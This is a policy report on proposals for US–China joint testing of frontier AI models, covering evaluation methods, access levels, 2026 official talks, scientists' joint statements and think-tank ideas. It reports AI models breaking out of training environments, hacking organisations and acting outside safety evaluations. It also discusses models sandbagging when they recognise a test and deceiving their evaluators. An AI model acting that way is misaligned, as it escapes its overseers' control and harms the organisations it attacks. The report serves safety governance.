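# Proposals for Joint US–China Evaluation of Frontier AI Models

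## What joint evaluation means and where official talks stand

Under proposals for joint evaluation, the United States and China would cooperate in testing their frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, for dangerous abilities. American and Chinese companies make most frontier models, so a model that could help someone grow a dangerous virus or shut down a hospital's computers will probably come from one of the two countries, and it could do harm in both. Scientists and policy researchers have proposed such cooperation since 2023, some through the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. The proposals range from modest ones, in which the two sides would trade test methods, to ambitious ones, in which they would attack the same model together or check each other's safety claims. The two governments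 have talked about AI risk on and off since 2024, but no known official text commits them to testing a model together.

### What a frontier model evaluation is

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards work. Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests. Most of the proposals concern dangerous abilities, especially in hacking and biology.

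*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used cyber test made up of 40 tasks from hacking competitions for human teams. The model controls a computer in a closed-off environment, where it types a command, reads the output and types another. It passes if it finds and submits the "flag", a secret string of characters hidden in the target system. For comparison with humans, each task lists the time the fastest team took in the original competition, which ranges from two minutes to about 25 hours. Without hints, the best models of 2024 solved only tasks that had taken those teams 11 minutes or less. The test has since become too easy for frontier models, and evaluators have moved on to simulated company networks, which work on the same principle.

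A score of this kind depends heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability through prompts, tools and repeated attempts. The same model will find more flags with better software or with ten tries instead of one. Two teams can therefore honestly report different scores for the same model on the same test.

Biology tests measure a model's ability to help make a pathogen indirectly, because a direct test would be too dangerous. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) contains 322 questions about practical problems in a virus laboratory. The test-taker is given the protocol of a failed experiment, and perhaps a photograph, and has to identify what went wrong. Virologists with internet access averaged about 22% on questions chosen to match their specialities, while OpenAI's o3, a leading model at the time, scored about 44%.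 This is evidence that the model had practical knowledge that textbooks tend to leave out. It is much weaker evidence that a novice using the model could do the laboratory work, which testers can establish only by watching novices try. The questions are also sensitive, because an attacker could use a good list of common laboratory problems as a study guide. Rival governments considering whether to share biology tests therefore have to weigh the risks of the tests as well as those of the models.

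### Joint, reciprocal and parallel testing

"Joint evaluation" covers three arrangements that ask for very different amounts of trust.

- **Joint testing:** American and Chinese testers plan a test together and run it on the same model or models. With a cyber test, they would agree on the tasks, the tools and the number of attempts, and look at the same logs afterwards.
- **Reciprocal testing:** each side tests the other side's models and reports what it finds. The testers can keep their methods to themselves, but each country has to let a rival examine its companies' products.
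- **Parallel testing:** each side tests only its own models but exchanges methods, and perhaps results, with the other. Neither side opens a model to the other, and each has to take the other's word for how the tests went.

Writers often use "joint testing" loosely for all three. The phrase "exchanging best practices" describes parallel testing at most, and perhaps only a conversation about it.

### What testers can learn at each level of access

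How much a tester can learn about a model depends on the access its developer provides. Levels of access are usually ranked from least to most intrusive.

A tester with access only to the **public interface** uses the model over the internet, as any customer would, and learns what an ordinary user could get out of the finished product. If the model refuses a task, the tester can't tell whether it lacks the ability or its safeguards blocked the request. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports an example that Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, gave the UN Security Council. OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform, in July 2026. When Delangue's team asked closed American models for help in fighting off the attack, the models' safeguards blocked the requests, so the team used an open Chinese model instead. A tester making the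 same requests would have learned little about what the American models could do.

Even this level of access makes distillation possible, because a developer can train its own model on the output that ordinary use of another developer's model supplies. On 8 September 2026, three US agencies formally accused six Chinese firms of distilling American models, and China called the accusation groundless (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*).

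**The interface with safeguards relaxed.** The developer still runs the model on its own machines but switches off the filters, or supplies a version that it has not trained to refuse. The tester can then measure the model's underlying ability, which matters if a criminal later finds a way round the safeguards. The developer can still see every question, and the tester has to trust the developer that this version is otherwise the same as the one on sale.

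Fine-tuning is further training on a small set of chosen examples. A developer can let testers fine-tune a model through an interface, without handing the model over. This shows testers what a determined attacker could get the model to do with modest effort, and how easily training removes its refusals. If a model underperforms on purpose because it recognises a test, fine-tuning on a few good worked examples can also restore the hidden ability.

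**Weights** are the learned numbers that make up a model, and whoever holds them can run and alter it. A tester with the weights can work unobserved, repeat a test as often as the hardware allows, and look inside the model for signs that it detects when it is being tested. Developers of closed models guard their weights closely because anyone who has them has a copy of the model. Testers need no permission to examine an open-weight model, since anyone can download its weights. OpenAI and Anthropic sell closed models, while several leading Chinese developers publish their weights, so American testers can already examine some Chinese models more deeply than Chinese testers can examine the best American ones.

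**The developer's staff and records.** Evaluators can use interviews, training logs and internal test reports to answer questions that probing the model cannot settle, such as whether the test questions leaked into the training data, whether the company saw a warning sign and carried on, and whether the model they received is the one customers use. This level of access does not necessarily include the others. A company could open its files to an inspector but refuse to hand over the weights, and some proposals depend on that combination.

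Three questions help compare the proposals. Which abilities or safeguards would be tested, on which models, and before or after release? Who would run the tests (government institutes, companies or independent scientists)? What access would the testers have? Many proposals cover what to test in detail but barely address access, which often determines whether a rival government could agree.

### Official talks since 2023

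Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in California in November 2023 to open government talks on AI, and delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to the two governments' accounts, the Americans raised Chinese misuse of AI and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their technology sector. The two sides issued no joint statement, and no second round followed under Biden. When Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, but this statement did not cover testing AI models.

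Official talks on AI lapsed for a long time after Donald Trump returned to office. Trump and Xi discussed an official AI dialogue at their Beijing summit in May 2026 but, as Lim and Kok reported, did not formalise it. Dylan Welch listed several accidents from that summer in the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*: OpenAI models broke out of their training environment and hacked both OpenAI and Hugging Face, Anthropic found that its models had compromised three other organisations, and Google's Gemini and the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi-K3 also acted outside the intended bounds of safety evaluations. Some of these accidents happened during tests, which is awkward for anyone who wants more testing. They also show that laboratories in both countries have this problem.

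Reuters reported in early September that the US and Chinese governments were preparing talks for the middle of the month. They would be the first official bilateral talks devoted exclusively to AI since Trump's second term began, according to the version of the story published in The Jerusalem Post as *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*. A White House official denied that any such meeting was scheduled. One anonymous source said Washington wanted to discuss monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks and had suggested that laboratories in both countries "police themselves" and share information.

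Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng held the talks in New York on 20 September. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to Sedensky (2026) in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua mentioned only issues "relating to AI". The Americans kept chip export controls out of the discussion, and by the next day Beijing had not said whether it accepted the proposal, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

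At a later briefing, China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the two countries' first dialogue on AI under their economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The two countries had already held AI talks in Geneva, outside that mechanism. The subject is now handled by trade and finance officials, who would have to bring in other people before they could agree on anything as technical as a test protocol.

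Xi's state visit followed from 23 to 25 September, and each government published its own account of the results. The American account is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese account is Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), which lists AI seventh. The two accounts nearly match on AI. Both include a regular dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by or in November, and a bilateral channel for incidents. Testing does not appear in Xinhua's item on AI or in the passages of the fact sheet that Stan (2026) quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

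According to the White House, both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but Xinhua's list uses "AI" throughout. Though small, this difference is a good reason not to treat one government's description of a shared understanding as proof that the other shares it.

Under the notification mechanism, one government tells the other that something has already gone wrong, whereas an evaluation is meant to find a danger before it does damage, so the mechanism is not a step towards joint evaluation. A government can send a notification without letting anyone examine a model, which takes much less trust than joint testing would. The mechanism also lacks detail. Stan pointed out that the fact sheet does not define an incident, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, added that it was unclear what each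 side would have to tell the other. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told Lim and Kok that the mechanism could still be useful because it does not require the two sides to establish strategic trust first.

Washington has set limits on how far the dialogue may go. Roytburg reported that on the morning of the summit Trump wrote of super intelligence, "I want to leave it exactly where it is". Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". These remarks leave room for a technical exchange between the two countries but would make it harder to turn one into binding rules.

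The closest an official has come to discussing evaluation is one sentence in a speech Bessent gave in New York on 10 November. He said that "we also expect to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models" before release, according to a Reuters report published in The Straits Times as *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The remark barely answers the three questions. Bessent named no particular danger and did not say who would test, and nothing in the remark suggests that either side would have access to the other's models. This is the most limited form of parallel testing, an exchange of methods with no mention of results, and it is only one government's expectation. The AI-generated summary above the same article presents that expectation as fact, stating that the dialogue "will share testing methods".

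Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If the Chinese side understands the agreement in the same way, it is broader than the Lima statement on nuclear weapons. Bessent's reported remarks did not mention exchanging testing methods. In the same interview, he said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to lead.

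It is also unclear whether the dialogue held its November round as a separate meeting. Two days before the Shenzhen summit, the governments had announced no date for one, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). On 24 November, Gilad Abiri was still arguing in a Caixin opinion piece, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), that the dialogue should next take up developers' duties before releasing a system. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

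## What the scientists' joint statements ask for

Scientists from the two countries have written much more about testing than their governments have. Their best-known texts come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a Track II series. Scientists, former officials and other experts attend such meetings in the hope of influencing governments, but do not speak for them. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing, both Turing Award winners, convened the first meeting in 2023 with Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang, also of Tsinghua. The Safe AI Forum, which takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, now runs the series. Each of the five meetings so far has ended with a joint statement.

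The scientists who signed the joint statements mostly want parallel testing, in which each country tests models at home under rules that others can accept, with many additional mechanisms. The statements from Oxford, Beijing, Venice and London do not call for American and Chinese testers to examine a model together, and the published summaries of the Shanghai statement do not mention such joint testing either.

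### Oxford and Beijing

The first meeting took place in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. Nineteen people signed the joint statement, four of whom worked at institutions in mainland China, according to the list published by the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Russell's research group at Berkeley (*Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, 2023). The signatories warned about convincing misinformation, terrorists who use AI to develop weapons of mass destruction, and future systems that escape human control.

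The scientists ask for testing in a passage on domestic regulation. They say governments should require independent third parties to audit frontier developers' model safety and information security. Developers should also send the authorities their risk assessments and predictions of how their systems will behave in outside tests. The predictions are a good idea, because a developer whose forecast is badly wrong does not understand its own model well, even if the model passes.

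The signatories said the auditors should be independent, but not who they should be or what they should have access to. They probably meant access to more than the public interface, since an auditor can't judge a company's security by using its product. The English and Chinese versions also differ slightly in strength. In English, developers of the most advanced models should demonstrate "to regulators' satisfaction" that their systems will not cross certain red lines, while in Chinese they must do so to obtain the regulator's approval, which sounds more like a licence. Neither version gives foreign testers a role.

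The Oxford signatories left the red lines undefined. Five months later, in March 2024, about 25 people met in Beijing and proposed five, which appear in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024):

- Autonomous replication or improvement: no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Creating a new system of similar or greater ability counts too.
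- Power seeking: no system should take actions that unduly increase its power and influence.
- Assisting weapon development: no system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
- Cyberattacks: no system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
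- Deception: no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross the other four lines.

Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, signed this time, as did Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, the organisers' account, also lists signatories from two Chinese developers, the chief executive of Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance. Nobody from an American frontier developer signed.

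Testers would have to check these lines in different ways. They would need a version of the system with relaxed safeguards to test the lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception, because these concern what a system can do. The line on power seeking concerns what a system actually does, so testers would have to watch its behaviour in situations it does not recognise as tests. Deception is the most awkward of the five, because a model that has crossed that line could invalidate the tests for the other four.

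The Beijing statement also proposes that countries adopt aligned requirements, and that access to global markets depend on whether an "international audit" finds a country's regulations up to standard. The auditors would therefore examine laws and perhaps the work of regulators, but not necessarily the models themselves.

The signatories would require developers to show convincingly that their models will not cross the lines, using test results, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. The signatories also wanted more investment in red-teaming and automated evaluation, but they did not say whose red teams would do the work or what access they would have.

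### The Venice framework

The third meeting, in Venice in September 2024, focused on enforcing the Beijing red lines, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), a report from the research organisation FAR.AI. The signatories warned of malicious use and loss of human control. They included Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, and the head of Singapore's AI safety institute. Sam Bowman of Anthropic and Tang Jie, the chief scientist of Zhipu AI, also signed, so the list included a researcher from a frontier developer in each country. Joint evaluation would require companies like theirs to open their models, though the signatures do not commit either employer to anything.

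IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) gives the most detail on testing of any statement in the series. Its main proposal is a "Safety Assurance Framework", a set of checks that each country would impose on its own developers.

The checks would become stricter as models become more capable. They depend on early-warning thresholds, levels of ability at which a model may be close to a red line. A developer would have to do only limited testing on a model that stayed below these thresholds. If the model crossed one, the developer would have to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough, and the state could forbid further training or release until independent experts approved the safety case. Monitoring would continue after release, and automatic checks could shut down a model running in conditions that its safety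 case did not cover.

The signatories wanted a safety case because they thought testing gives only a "coarse-grained understanding" of a model, so even a perfectly run joint test would not have satisfied them. The IDAIS text defines a safety case as a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, printed a different wording, which requires the developer to show in a transparent and explainable way that the probability of harm is low. Neither wording specifies how low the probability should be or which scientists' judgement would count.

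The signatories say states should require independent audits before release, by third parties with enough access to "developers' staff, systems and records" to verify what the developer claims. "Systems" could mean anything from a special interface to the model's weights, but the stated purpose helps narrow it down. Auditors would need the weights whenever a developer made a claim that could not be checked without them, so a developer could keep its weights private only by not making such claims.

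These audits would take place under national law, and other countries would become involved afterwards. The signatories expected national frameworks to vary and asked states to work towards "mutual recognition and commensurability". Under mutual recognition, an American authority would accept a Chinese audit of a Chinese model without repeating it, and vice versa. Commensurability means the results would be comparable, so a pass in one country would mean roughly the same as a pass in the other.

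The signatories also asked for research into ways for states to check a developer's evaluation results and confirm that the promised safeguards are in place. Later, the same methods might let one state verify another's claims. This is the closest the Venice text comes to letting China check an American model, or the reverse, but it is still some way from joint testing. The signatories asked for research into the methods, not for their immediate use, and wanted them to preserve privacy, so the checking state would learn whether a claim was true and as little else as possible. A verification paper that the Safe AI Forum published in November 2026 addresses this problem.

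### Shanghai and London

By the Shanghai meeting in July 2025, the scientists' main concern was deception. They said that some existing systems had already shown the ability and inclination to undermine their developers' efforts to control them. Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter from a Beijing safety organisation whose chief executive signed the statement, pointed out that earlier IDAIS statements had treated such risks as mostly future ones.

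According to Concordia AI, the signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Yao, Fu Ying, a co-founder of the Chinese developer StepFun, and Dan Hendrycks, an American safety researcher who advises Elon Musk's company xAI. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* also lists Wei Kai, who directs the AI institute at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. The academy plays an important part in safety evaluation in China, so at least one signatory came from an organisation that might have to carry out such tests.

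The organisers' summary of the statement contains three requests. Developers should have to carry out rigorous safety evaluations and red-teaming, and monitor their models before and after release. Countries should agree on "Global Verifiable Red Lines", with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. Researchers should work on systems that are safe by design. The international body could one day organise joint tests, but coordinating standards is a much smaller task. The summary does not specify who would run the tests or what access they would have.

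Summaries can easily overstate a text of this kind. A few days later in Shanghai, the World AI Conference, China's main AI event, published a Global AI Governance Action Plan that included shared platforms for "mutually recognized" safety testing. Concordia AI described the plan as a signal of support for measures "such as joint testing", which is a generous reading. Two countries can recognise each other's tests without taking part in them, and they could use a shared platform simply to run the same software on their own models. Concordia AI also noted that the plan came out under the conference's name and not directly from the central government.

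The Safe AI Forum and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative hosted the London meeting at the Royal Society on 17–19 April 2026, and all four founders took part. Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR), which Zhang founded, published the full statement in English and Chinese in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

The London statement is narrower than the earlier ones and covers criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors who use AI to launch cyberattacks or make biological weapons. The signatories expected that within a year, people with very few resources would be able to launch some kinds of cyberattack that previously only states could manage. They expected biological misuse to take longer, and mentioned loss of control mainly as a future danger. This narrower focus makes cooperation easier to defend in Washington and Beijing, since neither government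 wants non-state actors to have these capabilities.

The signatories also wrote that "leading AI jurisdictions" should develop "domestic capacity" to evaluate frontier systems for cyberattack capabilities, and they made the same request for biology. The Chinese version is, if anything, firmer, because it uses *zizhu*, which means roughly "self-directed" and which Chinese policy documents often use for technological self-reliance. The request covers only the testers' nationality, so an American institute that downloaded a Chinese open-weight model and tested it would be using its domestic capacity. Nothing in the statement discourages this.

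For biology, the signatories proposed tiers of oversight modelled on biosafety levels, which set stricter precautions for laboratories handling more dangerous organisms. The relevant authorities would get early access to models that might substantially help an attacker, so that developers would not be the only ones judging the danger. The London statement is vaguer than the Venice statement about what access would involve, and does not specify whether it would include the weights, a version with relaxed safeguards, or the company's staff and records.

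In one sentence, the London statement says that governments and developers should "jointly" establish the levels of cyber ability that trigger testing before release, and that a legal compact should back up those levels. The partners named are governments and companies, but the sentence could cover thresholds that several governments agree on together. That would be a real step towards a common standard, though the joint work would be on the thresholds rather than the tests.

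The statement does give the United States and China a particular responsibility for coordination. It also calls arrangements between the leading jurisdictions "essential", but in a passage about sharing signs of AI-enabled cyberattacks. Sharing such signs is closer to the incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September than to an evaluation.

The two versions may also give readers different impressions of how much cooperation the scientists want. In English, states should "commit to prevention efforts", while in Chinese they should commit to working *together* on prevention. The stakes are given as trillions of dollars and millions of lives in English, but hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives in Chinese. These differences are probably translation slips, and they don't change what the scientists ask for on testing. In an agreement between governments, though,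 a discrepancy over a word like "together" could cause a lot of trouble.

### The case for testing at home to a common standard

The approach in these statements has a big advantage over joint testing because no rival ever handles the model. An American company would not have to worry that Chinese testers were distilling its model or looking for weaknesses in its safeguards, and a Chinese company would have the same protection from American testers. Governments could also keep their most sensitive test questions secret. According to a New York Times report republished by Portside, signatories of the Venice statement wanted governments to know what was happening inside their own laboratories and to be able to warn each other of risks, without companies having to share proprietary information with competitors.

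Domestic testing could also reveal more about what a model can do. A national authority can require a company to hand over its records, make its staff available and supply a version of the model without safeguards, and it can prosecute the company for lying. A visiting team from a rival country would probably get only a supervised session with a finished product.

Mutual recognition would also be easier to sustain. Developers release new models every few months, and two governments that had to negotiate access to each one would quickly fall behind. Under mutual recognition, they would negotiate the standard once, revise it occasionally, and let their own institutes run the tests. Testing could continue even if relations between the countries deteriorated for a year.

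These proposals depend on each country believing the other's results, and there are good reasons why it might not. A government may want its leading companies to pass, and it may also want to hide what it has found, because a model that is unusually good at hacking is useful to an intelligence agency. The London signatories largely avoided this problem by concentrating on non-state actors, but a test that shows what a criminal could do with a model also shows what a state could do with it. The verification research proposed in Venice was meant to address this mistrust. Until it produces methods that work, mutual recognition between the United States and China would depend mostly on good faith.

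### What the statements leave open

A more basic difficulty would remain even if both sides were completely honest. A common standard has to specify which ability to test, what level counts as dangerous and how to measure it, and the scientists have not yet settled these things.

Four of the joint statements, issued over two and a half years, refer to thresholds without putting a figure on any of them. In Oxford, the signatories wanted governments to register models above "a certain capability threshold", and in Beijing they added computing power as an alternative measure. In Venice, they introduced early-warning thresholds but said that scientists still had to build more agreement on risks and red lines. In London, they asked governments and developers to set thresholds for cyber ability. The signatories did give a figure for safety spending in Oxford and Beijing, where they asked developers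 to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

The Beijing red lines are hard to apply. The line on cyberattacks requires "serious financial losses or equivalent harm", but the signatories did not say how much counts as serious, so it is unclear whether OpenAI's agents crossed it when they hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The wording also forbids the ability to carry out such an attack, even if no attack takes place. The London signatories say some frontier systems can already find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and browser, so on a strict reading the industry may have crossed this line already. The London statement does not mention red lines and focuses instead on delaying releases and controlling who gets access.

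Test procedures matter as much as thresholds. Suppose the two countries agree that a model is dangerous if it breaks into a simulated bank in at least half of their tests. The American institute gives the model one attempt per test, while the Chinese institute gives it ten and counts the test as a success if any attempt works. A model that succeeds in 10% of single attempts would score 10% in the United States and about 65% in China (1 − 0.9¹⁰, if the attempts are independent). China would classify the model as dangerous and the United States would not, even if neither institute cheated. To prevent this, the institutes would have to agree on the number of attempts, the tools, the time limit and many other details that the statements do not cover.

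The statements also leave open who would do the testing. The Oxford and Venice signatories wanted independent third parties, while those in London wanted national capacity and early access for "relevant authorities". A government institute is independent of the company it tests, but a foreign government may not regard it as independent of the state. The China AI Safety and Development Association, for example, presents itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. It is a coalition of institutions, and according to Concordia AI, a Chinese official confirmed at the 2025 World AI Conference that they set it up "with the support of the government". An American official who had to accept its members' results would want to know what that support involves.

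A short joint statement is a poor place for a test protocol. People from rival countries had a few days to agree on wording, and a precise threshold would have dated quickly. The Beijing signatories did say that someone needed to turn the red lines into tests before models came close to crossing them. Some of that work has since begun. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which co-hosted that month's dialogue, and Concordia AI published a risk management framework with red lines and early-warning indicators for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication. A companion report gave results for 18 leading models tested against these red lines and indicators.

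This shows that at least one side can fill the gaps. A common standard would require an American institute to adopt the same indicators or agree on a way to translate between the two sets, and the IDAIS statements do not explain how that would happen. Their vagueness may also have made them easier to welcome, since a government risks little by supporting a limit that nobody can yet measure. The organisers reported that Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the Beijing red lines.

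### Shared research on evaluation

The Singapore Consensus came out of a meeting held to agree on priorities for technical safety research. Singapore's government convened the meeting in April 2025, after the United States and Britain had refused to sign the declaration of that February's AI summit in Paris, as Euronews (2025) reported. More than 100 experts from eleven countries took part, according to The Decoder's *100 experts call for more research into the control of AI systems*. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025) lists eight planning committee members, including Xue Lan and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua. Six of the eight had already signed at least one IDAIS statement or would do so in summer 2025, so the two efforts are far from independent.

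Participants in the Singapore process had an easier task than the IDAIS signatories, because they had to agree only on which questions deserve study. Several of those questions are directly relevant to a common standard. The 2025 document has sections on assessing how a system tends to behave (its propensities) and the risk that humans lose control of it. These two topics correspond to the Beijing red lines that are hardest to test.

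*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in July 2026, still includes loss of control as a topic and has a section on secure evaluation infrastructure, which usually means the hardware, software and procedures that let outsiders test a model without leaking the model or the test questions. This infrastructure would be useful for Venice-style audits, and joint testing of closed models would hardly be possible without it. The new edition also sorts its research priorities by policy area, which should make it easier for officials to use. However, a shared research agenda does not oblige any country to use the resulting methods, and American and Chinese laboratories could work through the whole list without testing each other's models.

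Other unofficial channels have discussed related topics. During the 2025 World AI Conference, Concordia AI, the Carnegie Endowment, two Tsinghua centres and two Oxford groups hosted a workshop on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI. Chatham House rules prevent participants from revealing who said what, so the workshop offers little evidence of what either side would accept.

One of the two Tsinghua centres, the Center for International Security and Strategy, is also the Brookings Institution's partner in a long-running Track II dialogue on AI and security. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article on the centre's website, Dong argues that scientists in China, the United States and elsewhere should treat verifiable safety as a shared scientific project. They could work out which abilities need testing, what evidence a developer should provide before release,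 and how to check models independently without exposing weights or trade secrets. This is Dong's own argument, not a text negotiated by the Brookings–Tsinghua participants. It is a more practical assignment than most of the IDAIS statements give, since scientists could start on the first two questions without access to anyone's model.

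## Proposals to share test methods while each country tests its own models

The IDAIS scientists want American and Chinese tests to meet a common standard, so that each country can eventually accept the other's results. Several policy researchers, most of them in Washington, propose a more limited arrangement in which experts from the two countries share test methods, but each country keeps testing its own models and decides for itself what to do about the results.

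Matt Sheehan, a specialist in Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls this "AI safety in parallel". In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), he argues that binding agreements are probably out of reach for now, and that each government will make its most important decisions at home, out of self-interest. Even the leading scientists don't know how to keep AI safe as it grows more powerful. Sheehan therefore thinks it matters much more that both countries get better at building AI safely than that they do the same things.

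Talks would aim to make the systems built in both countries safer and to show each government what the other is doing about safety. The second aim matters because leaders who know nothing about a rival's testing will tend to assume that the rival has abandoned it to win the race. The official dialogue would handle the sensitive exchanges, and Track II meetings could handle the rest.

Sheehan thinks ways of testing for dangerous new abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or deliberately evading a human operator's control, would be among the most valuable things to exchange. But working out how to test for an ability can come close to working out how to build it. A tester who writes software to help a model carry out a long cyberattack, for instance, has also built a better hacking tool. Sheehan would therefore favour methods that add far more to safety than to capability. If a technique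 made a model "25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable", he would probably want even an adversary to adopt it.

Nobody has a scale for comparing those two percentages, so officials would have to apply the rule by judgement, and Sheehan did not specify whose judgement would count. If detailed exchanges looked too risky, he proposed that participants discuss broader approaches to testing. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) similarly suggested avoiding technical matters and discussing topics such as risk management protocols or incident reporting. Such general discussions would reveal little sensitive information, but a laboratory that already tests its models would not learn much from them.

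Sheehan expects that each country could learn from the other. Research on frontier AI safety is more established in the United States, while China has for four years required developers to register and test their models. The early Chinese rules mainly aimed to control information online, so American officials would probably learn more from them about running a testing regime than about detecting dangerous abilities.

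### Which tests the experts would discuss

The idea predates Sheehan's name for it. In May 2024, twelve days before the official talks in Geneva, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, published *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams 2024), a list of topics that Track II participants could safely discuss. Guest and Williams wanted to avoid both "proliferation", in which a rival learns how to build more dangerous systems, and "unintended capabilities disclosure", in which a rival learns how capable a country's systems already are.

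Many topics passed this test, including how developers organise audits and red-teaming, lessons from regulation, red lines, and some technical safety research, such as methods for noticing when a system behaves abnormally. Guest and Williams separated tests of offensive abilities, such as knowing how to build a bioweapon, from tests of evasive ones, such as a model's ability to copy itself to a server that its developer doesn't control. They would share technical details only of the tests for evasive abilities. Testers often use prompts or further training to strengthen the ability they are looking for, so instructions for a good bioweapons test are partly instructions for getting bioweapons help out of a model. Sharing tests for evasive abilities is less risky because a rival has much less use for a model that escapes from its own operators.

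Even tests for evasion carry some risk to share. Guest and Williams pointed out that methods for testing whether a model can replicate itself might help people build better AI agents.

Two years later, a proposal covered offensive abilities as well. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) proposed that the two governments exchange testing protocols and red-teaming techniques for a short list of risks. The list might start with cyberattacks, biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and reliability failures, such as defective code, that could catastrophically harm critical infrastructure. The tests would take place before a model's release. This initial list does not include evasion of human control, which Guest and Williams considered the safer subject, although MacCarthy and Schonander also proposed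 discussing ways to keep models inside secure environments.

*America and China Can Make AI Safer*, a *Foreign Affairs* article by the AI researchers Christina Knight and Scott Singer (2026), proposes that the two countries discuss how they run offensive tests without revealing the tests' content. They would discuss how to set up red-teaming experiments and how to expand them, for example by having language models do the attacking instead of human experts, or by probing models that browse the web or write code on their own. They would not share the specific tactics that make a model misbehave or the exact biological or chemical knowledge that would make a model dangerous.

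Knight and Singer also wanted testing to continue after release, because models change and users find new uses for them. They would let the two sides discuss safeguards outside the model, such as content filters and limits on use, but would exclude anything that requires access to a model's inner workings.

Just before the Beijing summit, Sheehan's Carnegie colleague Singer (2026) repeated the main points in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*. Singer cited the Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests for extreme risks as evidence that China now takes these dangers seriously. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had said the laboratory's results were similar to his own company's. If so, the Chinese testers reached them without an official exchange. That makes them more credible partners, but also suggests they may need less help with the basics than some American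 writers assume.

Chinese researchers have made similar suggestions. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao Qian (2026), deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, sees room for "convergence" on evaluation methods and on what testing developers should do before release. A joint technical working group would meet regularly to exchange experience. Convergence is more ambitious than Sheehan's proposal because it would make the two countries' methods more alike. But Xiao discusses it only in relation to AI malfunctions and does not describe any particular test or threshold. Xiao considers misuse the most promising area for early cooperation, but the suggestions there include voluntary lists of unacceptable cyber activities and no tests.

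The word "joint" in these Chinese texts is easy to misread as meaning joint testing. Xiao's article proposes a joint working group but does not propose that its members test a model together. Another article from Tsinghua CISS supports "joint discussions on AI evaluation and safety testing", where "joint" describes the discussions.

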